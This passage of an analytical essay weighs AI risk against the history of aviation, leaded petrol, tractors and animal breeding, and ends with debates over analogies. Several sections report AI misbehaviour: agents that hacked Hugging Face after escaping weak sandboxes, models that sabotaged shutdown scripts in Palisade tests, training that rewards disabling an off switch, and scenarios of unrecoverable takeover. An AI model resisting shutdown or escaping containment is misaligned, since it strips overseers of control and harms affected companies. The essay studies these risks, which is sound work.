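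So thinking about a machine's dangers before it exists can be useful, although it can't replace testing the machine. Researchers also disagree about whether the design for human-level AI is still missing. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs before it can match human intelligence, but he admits that many of his colleagues think existing methods only need to be scaled up. If his colleagues are right, the design already exists and, by LeCun's own reasoning, it is time for safety engineering.

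### What made correction possible

The Comet's failures were local. They killed the people on board but left the airline, the Navy and the laboratory at Farnborough unharmed. They were also obvious, since people notice within hours when an airliner doesn't arrive. Only about twenty Comets had entered service, so the authorities could ground them all, and passengers could go back to propeller aircraft. The fault in the cabin also stayed the same while engineers tested for it, whereas an AI system acting as an agent might behave differently during a test.

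Carmakers took far longer to correct dangers that lacked these features. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923. The next year several workers at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning. These deaths were sudden and easy to trace, and the companies suspended sales until 1926. Exhaust fumes harmed millions of other people slowly, and no single event like a crash revealed the damage, so people didn't learn quickly from using leaded petrol. The United States didn't begin phasing it out until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

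Like the Comet, an AI model can be withdrawn from service if it runs only on its company's own computers. The company can do this in an afternoon, which is easier than recalling cars. But nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. Stopping also becomes harder as people come to depend on a machine. In 1954 air travel could continue without the Comet, but a hospital or bank that had replaced its staff with AI would have more trouble doing without it.

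### A failure that ends the learning

People who fear an AI takeover accept most of what LeCun says about engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known of them, thinks people would work out how to make a superintelligent system safe if they had unlimited attempts. But in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues that they have to succeed on what he calls the first critical try, the first time a system is powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. After a takeover, nobody would be in a position to hold an inquiry like the one that followed a crash near Elba.

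A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that engineers must learn from k failures before a technology is safe, and that each failure has a chance q of being one from which society can't recover. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing the process is

(1 − q)^k

For cars and airliners, q was effectively zero, so society could survive any number of failures and learn from them. The table gives the result for other values of q, chosen only as examples.

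| Failures needed | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |

Even a small chance that any one failure is unrecoverable becomes serious if engineers need to learn from as many failures as aircraft makers did. We can't estimate this risk for AI from road and air statistics, because they come entirely from technologies for which it was zero. They show how well people learn when they can always try again.

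LeCun argues that q will stay near zero because AI develops in steps. Companies release weak systems before strong ones, and people study what goes wrong and use it to improve the next system. Most of the k failures would therefore happen while AI is too weak to do irreparable damage. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who imagines a superintelligence appearing without weaker systems before it.

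But slow progress doesn't remove the critical try. However small the steps are, one of them produces the first system that could prevent people from correcting it, much as Jones's steadily improving chess program at some point became better than the grandmaster. The argument therefore depends on whether the failures of weaker systems show how the stronger one will fail. The Comet gives a reason to doubt that they will. It flew for well over a year and a half before the crash off Elba, and each uneventful flight seemed to confirm that the cabin was sound while the cracks were growing.

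### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked and got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls such incidents totally preventable.

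The incident supports him because the damage was limited, outsiders found out about it, and within weeks people could discuss its cause and demand repairs. The fault also looks like one that engineers know how to fix. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher agrees with LeCun that AI companies understand too little about security.

That researcher, however, sees the weakness as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. The sandbox corresponds to Whittle's test stand. LeCun's whole argument relies on developers being able to test a dangerous machine where its failures can't spread, and a leading company failed to provide such a place. The failure was preventable, but that is little comfort, since a better fatigue test would also have prevented the Comet disasters. People could recover from this mistake with the systems of 2026, but they might not recover from the same mistake with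 a system capable of taking over.

Outsiders also look for mistakes in some AI developers' safety arguments before an accident happens. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed developers' own reports on the risks of their systems. Such reviews support LeCun's argument. De Havilland's fatigue test had no comparable outside check before the crashes.

But a model can be safe because its developers have made it reliable, or only because it is too weak to do great harm. Airliners are safe in the first way, since engineers made them safer while also making them larger and faster. LeCun relies partly on the second. In Seoul, 박 reports, he said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. If AI is safe today largely because its abilities are limited, its developers are working to remove the limits that keep it safe.

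## The argument that progress levels off, as aircraft speed did

If AI stopped improving before it could take over, engineers could learn from as many failures as they needed. People who think it may stop short of that point use the history of flight in two ways. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan use it to argue that fast growth in a technology flattens out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses it to argue that today's AI is the wrong kind of machine for reaching human-level intelligence, however much it improves. Continued fast progress would be evidence against the first argument but might not be evidence against Brooks's, since aircraft got faster for seventy years and still couldn't fly to the Moon.

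Ceglowski gave his version in a talk in September 2014, which he put online the next year as Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014). He asks the audience to imagine a Boeing engineer in 1965, born around the time of the first powered flights, who has since seen jet airliners and astronauts in orbit. That engineer would have expected routine supersonic travel and Moon bases by 2014. Instead he would have found the Boeing 787, which looks much like the 707 and flies more slowly. Ceglowski predicted that the internet of 2060 would likewise be recognisably the same as that of 2014. He was talking about computers and the web, but Narayanan applied the point to AI in 2024, using a graph of airspeed records to warn that a steep rise in capability can flatten.

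### The speed record and the speed of passengers

The first officially recognised airspeed record was 41 km/h, set in Paris in November 1906. The record reached 755 km/h in 1939 and 3,530 km/h in July 1976, set by a US Air Force SR-71 Blackbird spy plane. No piloted jet has officially flown faster since. From 1906 to 1976 the record grew by an average of 6.6 per cent a year. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would now be about 85,000 km/h, twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

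Growth in aircraft speed slowed before it stopped. It averaged about 9 per cent a year up to 1939 and about 4 per cent between 1945 and 1976, and the last eleven years of that period added only 6 per cent in total. The pattern also differed by type of engine.

| Engine | Aircraft | Year | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 1939 | 755 km/h |
| Piston | P-51 "Voodoo" | 2017 | 855 km/h |
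| Turboprop | Tupolev Tu-114 | 1960 | 877 km/h |
| Jet | Lockheed SR-71 | 1976 | 3,530 km/h |
| Rocket | North American X-15 | 1967 | 7,274 km/h |

The speed record for piston aircraft rose only 13 per cent in the 78 years after 1939. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, so designers who wanted more speed had to change to jets. The long rise in the overall record therefore consists of several S-curves stacked on one another, each rising fast at first and then flattening.

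Passengers have always flown well below the record speed, and airliners stopped getting faster earlier. By Ceglowski's figures, a Junkers airliner of the 1920s flew at 170 km/h, the DC-3 of the 1930s at 333, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s at 480 and the 707 of the 1950s at nearly 1,000. The 787 flies at about 900. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but no airline has replaced it.

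### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Part of the reason is physical. The force of air resistance on an aircraft is

D = ½ρv²CA

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, A is a measure of the aircraft's size, and C depends on its shape. At twice the speed in the same air the force is four times as large, and so, roughly, is the fuel burned per kilometre. Jets avoid some of this by flying high, where the air is thin. But near the speed of sound shock waves form and C rises sharply, and well beyond it the air heats the aircraft so much that designers need expensive materials.

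Supersonic aircraft could fly despite all this, so physics alone doesn't explain why airlines gave up on them. Ceglowski adds that they were noisy and their exhaust damaged the ozone layer. The US Air Force flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months and found that people minded the sonic booms. Most importantly, very few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours rather than six. Boeing had put its best engineers on a supersonic airliner meant to fly at 2,900 km/h, and regarded the 747 as a stopgap. Congress stopped funding the supersonic project in 1971, and the 747 became the standard long-distance airliner.

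AI could meet similar obstacles, but the evidence on cost is mixed. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. But a falling price for existing performance doesn't show that the next improvement will be affordable. Flying at 900 km/h also became much cheaper after 1960, while flying faster stayed expensive.

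There are also signs that AI is already good enough for many users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that for most household uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of November 2026, is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, strongly recommends Fable for long and difficult tasks. Air forces kept paying for speed for years after airlines lost interest. Companies that want AI to do research or write software have a similar reason to pay for more capable models, because solving a harder problem is worth much more to them than saving three hours is to a tourist.

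Ceglowski's own evidence from computing shows how progress can stop on one measure and continue on another. Around 2005 Intel was working on a 7 GHz processor, but it gave off 150 watts of heat. The company switched to putting several slower processors on each chip, which programmers found hard to use. Neural networks consist largely of calculations that many processors can do at the same time, so AI developers could keep using the growth in computing power after it had stopped making ordinary programs faster.

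### Trends that stopped and started again

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine published an extrapolation of vehicle speeds since 1820 in the magazine *Analog*. On that trend, vehicles would pass the speed of light by 1982. The crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon in 1969 at about 39,900 km/h, so vehicles would have had to become 27,000 times faster in the next thirteen years. There was already reason to reject the extrapolation in 1961, because physicists had known since 1905 that nothing can be accelerated past the speed of light.

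AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looks at what usually happens between such extremes, using eleven series of measurements that include power station efficiency, bridge length and particle accelerator energy. The series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years. The land speed record stalled for 12 years from 1909, for 24 years from 1939 and for 27 years from 1970. A jet-powered car set the current record of 1,228 km/h in 1997.

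These averages are rough at best, because AI Impacts picked out the plateaus by eye, their lengths range from five years to more than fifty, and some hadn't ended when the data did. Still, they are evidence against treating a pause as a permanent limit. One explanation AI Impacts gives is that engineers improve a basic design until little is left to gain, and progress resumes when someone introduces a new design. Its other explanations include physical limits, regulation, price changes and researchers moving to other work, as in the Second World War.

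### Forecasts of flattening that failed

Scott Alexander replied to the argument that progress levels off in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He accepts that every exponential trend eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve, but denies that this shows when the trend will flatten.

The standard formula for an S-curve shows why the timing is so hard to predict:

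P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

P is the quantity that grows, L is its ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and m is the time at which P reaches half the ceiling. Early on, the curve is almost the same as a pure exponential, falling below it by a fraction P/L. When P is a tenth of its ceiling, for example, it is only a tenth lower than it would have been with no ceiling. Measurements of AI's abilities are seldom accurate enough to detect a difference that small, so a forecaster who has only the early part of the curve can fit many ceilings to it about equally well.

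Alexander gives three examples of people who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off in countries where they then kept falling. The International Energy Agency made the same mistake about the growth of solar power year after year in its *World Energy Outlook*. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's graph of how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and predicted that the trend would flatten. The next model to come out did better than their curve.

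Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Someone could make a similar list of forecasts that extrapolated trends too far, starting with Stine's. But the examples do show that experienced forecasters can spend years expecting a trend to bend without identifying anything that would bend it.

### Where the 22 per cent comes from

Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. For anyone who lacks that understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and gives a 22 per cent chance that it will end within two more years.

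To derive this figure, suppose that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. Let u be the fraction of its life that has already passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The trend's total life is then 7/u years. This is longer than t years if u is less than 7/t, so the chance that the trend survives to age t is

S(t) = 7/t, for t of 7 or more

The chance that it stops within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or about 22 per cent. The same calculation works for other periods.

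| Further years | Chance that the trend has stopped by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 63 | 90% |

The median is seven further years. Alexander writes that a trend will continue this long "on average", but the mean is infinite. The mean is the sum of the chances of survival over all future years, and this total, 7 ln(t/7), grows without limit as t increases, because the rule leaves a small chance that a trend will last enormously long.

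The result depends heavily on when we say the trend began. If we date it from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the chance that it stops within two years falls to 12.5 per cent. If we date it from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the chance that it stops by December 2026 is 47 per cent.

Lindy's law is inappropriate when we know something about the process. A woman of 90 doesn't have an even chance of living to 180, and Stine's trend could not continue past the speed of light, however long it had lasted. The rule also fails if we aren't observing the trend at a random moment, for instance because people start debating a trend only when it looks ready to break. In July 1976 the rise in the airspeed record was seventy years old, so the rule implied a 3 per cent chance that it would end within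 two years, but it had just ended. Anyone who had noticed how little the record had risen since 1965 could have made a better forecast.

Engineering knowledge alone would not have been enough to predict where the speed record would stop, though. Alexander writes that a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets, jet engines that use the aircraft's own speed to compress the air, reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h. But the X-7, an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, flew at more than 4,600 km/h in the 1950s. The piloted record stopped where it did mostly because no government would pay for a faster piloted jet, which Alexander also mentions. A forecast about AI likewise has to cover both what the technology can do and what investors and governments will pay for.

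### AI's progress up to December 2026

When Narayanan used the airspeed graph, AI progress did seem to be slowing. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have scored as follows:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
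| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

The best score rose by less than three points in the fourteen months after GPT-4. At that pace, it would have reached about 134 by November 2026. But since reasoning models arrived, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models of the older type. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives 168 for mid-November. Its newsletter of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record.

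Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as new results come in, so a difference of a point or two between publications means little. The scale is also partly a convention, so a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't mean that AI becomes more useful by the same amount each year. But these figures show no sign of a plateau. Narayanan's warning that growth can flatten is true of every trend, but the slow period of 2023 and 2024 was not the top of the curve. It looks more like the years around 1940, when piston aircraft were near their limit and jets were about to replace them.

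Scores on a single test do level off, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that, on its most difficult level, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent by the middle of the year. In September OpenAI reported 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The top score can now rise by only two more points, but that is a limit of the test and not of the models.

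AI also improves faster in some fields than in others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics scale but scored 164 on software engineering, behind an older Claude model. Results in ordinary work are weaker still. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The gap between test results and ordinary work resembles the gap between the aircraft speed record and the speed of airliners. A model can set records on tests for years before it does ordinary work satisfactorily, and the two kinds of progress could stop at different times.

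### Brooks's aeroplane and rocket

Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, makes an argument that doesn't depend on a slowdown. In the 2020 essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders. He compares deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's AI, to the engine that made powered flight possible, and expects it to transform the world as aviation did. But he likens reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, and says that no improvement to the basic design of current AI will get there, even in a hundred years, so somebody will have to invent the equivalent of the rocket.

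He adds that nobody knows how hard this will be. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, its gravity would be twice as strong at the surface, and he thinks chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. The physics supports him. The ratio between a rocket's mass at launch and its mass when the fuel is gone has to be at least

e^(v/c)

where v is the speed it must reach and c is the speed of its exhaust. On the larger planet v would double, which squares the ratio. A rocket that now has to weigh ten times its final mass would have to weigh a hundred times as much. An unknown difficulty can therefore make a great difference to how long an invention takes.

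A weakness of the comparison is that we know why an aeroplane can't reach the Moon, but Brooks doesn't name anything that human-level intelligence requires and neural networks can't have. An aeroplane's wings need air to hold it up and its engines need oxygen from the air, and there is no air in space. By his own account, Brooks held the belief first and then looked for an analogy that fitted it. The analogy makes his view easy to understand, but the reason to accept it would have to come from AI research.

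His forecast has fared badly since 2020, at least in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which calculations are hard even to approximate, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published on LessWrong that December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports two solved problems in black hole physics. It also reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

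The reasoning models are still neural networks trained by deep learning, which is the design Brooks said would never be enough. He could reply that they are a new invention, as the rocket was, but even then the invention came only four years after his essay.

He can defend himself better by pointing to what AI still can't do. Hong's results show that the best models fall short of a competent employee, and Mowshowitz reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because its abilities are so uneven. AI has therefore not reached human level in every respect. But this unevenness is also a problem for the comparison. A reader commented under the essay that there are many useful things between current AI and human-level AI, whereas there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon. An aeroplane is no use for getting halfway to the Moon,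 but an AI system can be far better than people at proving theorems while being worse at ordinary office work.

### A plateau above human level

Even if AI progress levels off, the danger depends on how capable AI is by then. The fastest bird in level flight, according to *Aircraft Speed Records*, is the red-breasted merganser, at 129 km/h. Airliners levelled off at seven times that speed and piloted jets at 27 times. An S-curve does not have to level off near the abilities of the animal or person that the machine competes with.

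Farm tractors are a closer parallel. AI Impacts finds that their average fuel efficiency didn't improve from 1940 until its data end thirty years later. Yet American farmers gave up most of their remaining horses and mules in the twenty years after 1940. Manufacturers kept improving tractors in other ways, but tractors were already fuel-efficient enough to replace the animals once farmers bought more of them. If AI levelled off when it could do most jobs for less than a person's upkeep, wages could keep falling for decades afterwards as employers adopted it.

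The same is true of the risk that people lose control. If a model stopped improving slightly above human level, very many copies of it could still run at once. Stewart cites an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, if they run on cheap models. A plateau below human level in planning, persuasion and computer security would be much more reassuring, because people would have a good chance of noticing and stopping a system that worked against them.

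A plateau could also make AI safer by giving engineers time. Because cruising speeds stopped rising, engineers could study the same basic kind of airliner for half a century and correct its faults. AI developers have never had that much time, since a leading model is out of date within months. But a plateau would come too late to help if AI reached Yudkowsky's first critical try before progress levelled off.

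## The objection that AI is a different kind of thing

The transport comparisons treat AI as a machine like a tractor or a jet engine. Some critics reply that AI is not that sort of machine, so the history of machines may not apply to it. Others think that no argument about AI should depend on a comparison, however apt.

### Built and bred technology

Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, defines technology as anything people have designed or shaped to suit their needs. This includes canals and dogs, but not natural rivers or wolves. People build a car from parts, and with enough time its engineers could explain why each part is there. Ruby groups AI with wheat and horses, which people shaped without designing their parts.

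The way developers train a language model shows why. The model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how it turns input into output. They start out random. A program gives the model a passage of text and measures how well it predicts the next word. The error is usually

E = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If p is 0.1, the error is 2.3, and if p is 0.5, the error is 0.7. The program then changes each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

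new w = old w − η(∂E/∂w)

Here ∂E/∂w is how fast the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then give the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Developers choose a model's training text, tasks and scoring, but not what each weight does. Similarly, a breeder chooses horses by how well they pull, without knowing which genes make them strong. Selection can also produce traits that nobody chose. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev's team in Siberia bred foxes for tameness alone, and some of their descendants had floppy ears and patchy coats. Critics note that the foxes came from fur farms and may already have carried some of these traits. Training a model for high scores can also teach it to cheat where cheating scores well.

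This difference matters most for LeCun's argument that engineers find and fix faults. Investigators traced the Comet's failure to the corners of openings in its cabin, so de Havilland could strengthen them. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually can't identify the weights responsible. Instead, they train it further and test whether the behaviour has stopped, much as a trainer works with a horse that kicks. The behaviour may come back in a situation they didn't test.

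But Ruby's contrast between built and bred is less sharp in practice, because people have often built working machines before fully understanding them. De Havilland's engineers designed the Comet's cabin but didn't know how long it would last. Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824.

The other transport arguments hardly depend on how people make the technology. A farmer gave up his horses because a tractor did the work more cheaply, and he would have done the same for a strong and cheap enough breed of ox. Progress in breeding can level off too. The racehorse Secretariat's record time in the 1973 Kentucky Derby has stood for more than fifty years.

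Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that AI is one kind of thing. People use the term for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate text or recommend products. Some of these fit Ruby's description better than others. IBM's engineers wrote much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand, so it was more like a car. Bender's point is a good reason to specify which systems a comparison covers. The forecasts of lost jobs and lost control mostly concern large language models and the agents built on them, and training does shape these systems.

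### Where the breeding comparison fails

A trained model differs from a horse in several ways that affect how well people can control it.

| | Car | Working horse | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people make it | Assemble designed parts | Choose which animals breed | Adjust weights to improve a score |
| Time between versions | Years | Years | Months |
| What its makers can examine | Every part | The body and genes, and little of the mind | Every weight, though they understand few |
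| Exact copies | Nearly | Only clones, and these still differ | Yes |
| Aims of its own | None | Food, safety, company | Disputed |

A breeder can choose only between whole animals. The standard formula for the result is

R = h²S

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, h² is the heritability of the trait, and R is the average gain in their offspring. If the parents can pull 100 kg more than average and the heritability is 0.3, their foals will pull about 30 kg more, and the breeder has to wait years to find out. Training adjusts each weight by its own calculated amount, many thousands of times in a single run. This gives developers much finer control over the score than a breeder has over a horse's strength. It helps them only if the score measures what they want.

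Developers can also save a copy of a model, run the same test on it thousands of times and change its weights to see what happens, which no breeder could do with a horse. Horses had hunger and fear long before anyone bred them, whereas a model starts as random numbers, without an inherited drive to survive. Someone who pictures AI as an animal may therefore expect instincts it doesn't have. But the model learns from the writing of people who do have such drives, and from tasks that reward it for getting things done.

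The comparison with horse breeding is also too reassuring in one respect. Breeding changed horses a great deal but never made one more intelligent than its breeder, whereas leading AI developers are trying to build systems more capable than themselves.

### Whether AI can resist being stopped

A car has no aims and does not resist being stopped. Its brakes may fail, and Whittle's first jet engine kept running after he closed the fuel valve, but neither fault adapts to people's attempts to fix it. A horse can bolt or learn to open a gate. People who fear losing control of AI expect an AI agent, a system that takes many steps towards a goal on its own, to be more like the horse but much better at planning.

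The agent would not need a survival instinct for this. Suppose that training gives it 1 point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and that operators interrupt a fraction p of its tasks. If it leaves its off switch alone, it scores 1 − p on average. If it disables the switch it always finishes, but it loses f points whenever someone notices, which happens with probability d. Its average score is then 1 − df, so disabling the switch pays when

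p > df

Suppose an agent earns one point for each task it completes and none for a task that operators interrupt. Operators interrupt a fifth of the tasks, and the penalty for disabling the off switch is 0.3 points. If they always notice a disabled switch, the agent averages 0.8 points per task by leaving it alone and 0.7 by disabling it. If they notice only half the time, disabling it earns 0.85, so training will reinforce the behaviour the penalty was meant to prevent. Real training is more complicated, and a larger penalty would solve the problem in this example. But the example shows how an agent could learn to resist interruption merely because interruptions lower its score.

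Agents have behaved this way in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown program and carried on, in some cases despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind concluded that the instructions had been ambiguous, because the models had also been told to finish the problems. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. In Palisade's later tests, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not always end it.

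Sceptics read such results as faults in software. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are nothing like a separate species. LeCun says that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did exactly what people had asked them to do.

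People can own something and still fail to control it, as when a horse throws its owner. The sceptics' stronger argument is that an AI's behaviour in a test doesn't show that it has a lasting aim. If an agent sabotages a shutdown because its instructions conflict, better instructions may be enough to fix the problem, as LeCun would expect, but rewriting one instruction won't help if training has made the agent resist interruptions in general. The cause affects how to fix the agent more than how much harm it does, because a company whose computers it breaks into suffers the same loss either way.

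theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks that aims are a distraction. What could make AI unique, on this view, is that it may come to do everything a person can do. When AI can't yet do some task, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. For the comparison with horses this is right, because tractors had no aims and replaced horses anyway. But theahura goes on to say that it is almost a tautology that no jobs would then be left for people. That doesn't follow, since people would keep a comparative advantage in something, although the work might not pay enough to live on.

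Aims matter to Lowenstein's argument because it gives AI the farmer's role. Only tests of AI systems can show whether they have such aims.

### Whether analogies should carry an argument

Matthew Barnett, whose wage model appeared earlier, argued in January 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies when discussing AI risk. He thinks people choose an analogy for the picture it evokes, and listeners then mistake that picture for a model of how AI works.

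One of Barnett's examples is a comparison that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra repeated on a podcast. She said that training an AI might be like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is charming while small but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why a golden retriever would not be an equally valid comparison. He accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows that an AI could turn out to have aims its makers didn't intend, but says it doesn't show that this is likely.

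His other example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, so a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want another. Barnett asks why we shouldn't instead compare training with what one person learns in a lifetime. He cites the researcher Quintin Pope, who denies that people today are like a system trained in one environment and used in another. People learn throughout their lives, so Pope compares our ancestors and ourselves to two separate systems trained on different data.

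The retriever is more than a counterexample to the chimpanzee, because comparing the two shows what researchers need to find out about training. For thousands of years people have bred from the dogs that were good to live with, and nobody has done this with chimpanzees. Which animal is the better analogy for AI therefore depends on whether training selects for goodwill towards people or only for behaviour that people rate highly. This is the sort of causal connection that Hesse asked for, though researchers can't learn from either animal what AI training selects for.

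Barnett also offers his own picture, which he calls deliberately evocative. He expects AI systems to fit into society, because people will shape them for largely human roles and train them on human writing. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One reader replied that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, taken from moving in a straight line, and that informal thinking always depends on metaphors. An openly stated analogy at least lets other people see the argument. Another reader suggested treating analogies as weak evidence that ranks below models and base rates. On this view, it is fair to answer one analogy with another as long as both sides then discuss which fits better.

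Using base rates doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone has to choose the reference class. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *the technology bucket error* objects to treating AI as an exception to the general rule that technology is good. According to a reply, the answer depends partly on whether the class includes technology designed to cause harm, such as weapons. People who disagree about AI are likely to also disagree about which class to use.

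A practical way to apply the ranking is to remove the source case from an argument and see what remains. In Barnett's wage model, pay could fall below subsistence, as the pessimists conclude, and the equations don't depend on the comparison with horses. Without the jet engine, LeCun's argument still includes the claim that people learn from failures they can recover from, which we can check against the way AI systems fail. If we remove the rocket from Brooks's argument, little remains except his belief that neural networks can't reach human level.

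### When a difference is the lesson

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, listed 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, ranging from fire and the human brain to first contact with aliens. He also described cases where the choice of analogy influenced how lawmakers and courts dealt with the internet.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) find the same problem in the law on digital currencies. American authorities treat such assets as property for tax, as commodities for one regulator and as securities if they pass a certain legal test. The European Union's AI Act similarly treats AI partly as a product that needs checks before sale, partly as infrastructure and partly as an intermediary that owes people information. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this an "analogy trap" and propose treating some AI systems, whether or not they are conscious, as actors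 in society alongside people, states and companies, because of the decisions these systems make. This draws attention to effects that product law can miss, but it still relies on analogy, since they model the new category on states and companies.

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that a nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of device, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and is hard to detect. Hatz argues that such a difference can be instructive, because it shows which nuclear policies not to copy. For example, inspectors can look for uranium and the plants that enrich it, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy. Several proposals in the review focus instead on the supply of advanced chips, which, like uranium, are physical objects.

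Nuclear history can also be a reason to reject a plan. Toby Ord, one of the writers in the review, points out that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that developers can't safely leave research on controlling AI until just before they build a powerful system, because their key ideas would leak and, with rivals close behind, they would have little time for that research.

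Hatz's review shows that such uses exist, but not how often the comparison has misled people. It covers only works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case in some detail, and most people who think the comparison is worthless have no reason to write such a work.

The authorities could ground the Comet airliner, but nobody can withdraw an AI model from use once people have downloaded it. Regulators therefore have a reason to test downloadable models before release.

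### Experiments on metaphor

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the words people use for AI distort their understanding and misdirect policy. The paper responds to Donald Trump's proposal, in a speech to the United Nations that September, to call advanced AI "super intelligence". Sinha blames broken metaphors for both the panic and the hype about AI. Psychologists can test whether metaphors have that much influence.

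In the best-known experiments, which Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published in 2011, students read a short report about crime in an imaginary city. The statistics were the same for everyone, but some students read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting the city. Nearly three quarters of those who read about a beast suggested tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. Most students gave the statistics as their reason, and hardly any named the metaphor. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found an effect again in 2015, after revising the answer choices.

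Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) also found that the name given to a decision-making system changed how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. They ran two studies, with 397 and 622 people, using terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence".

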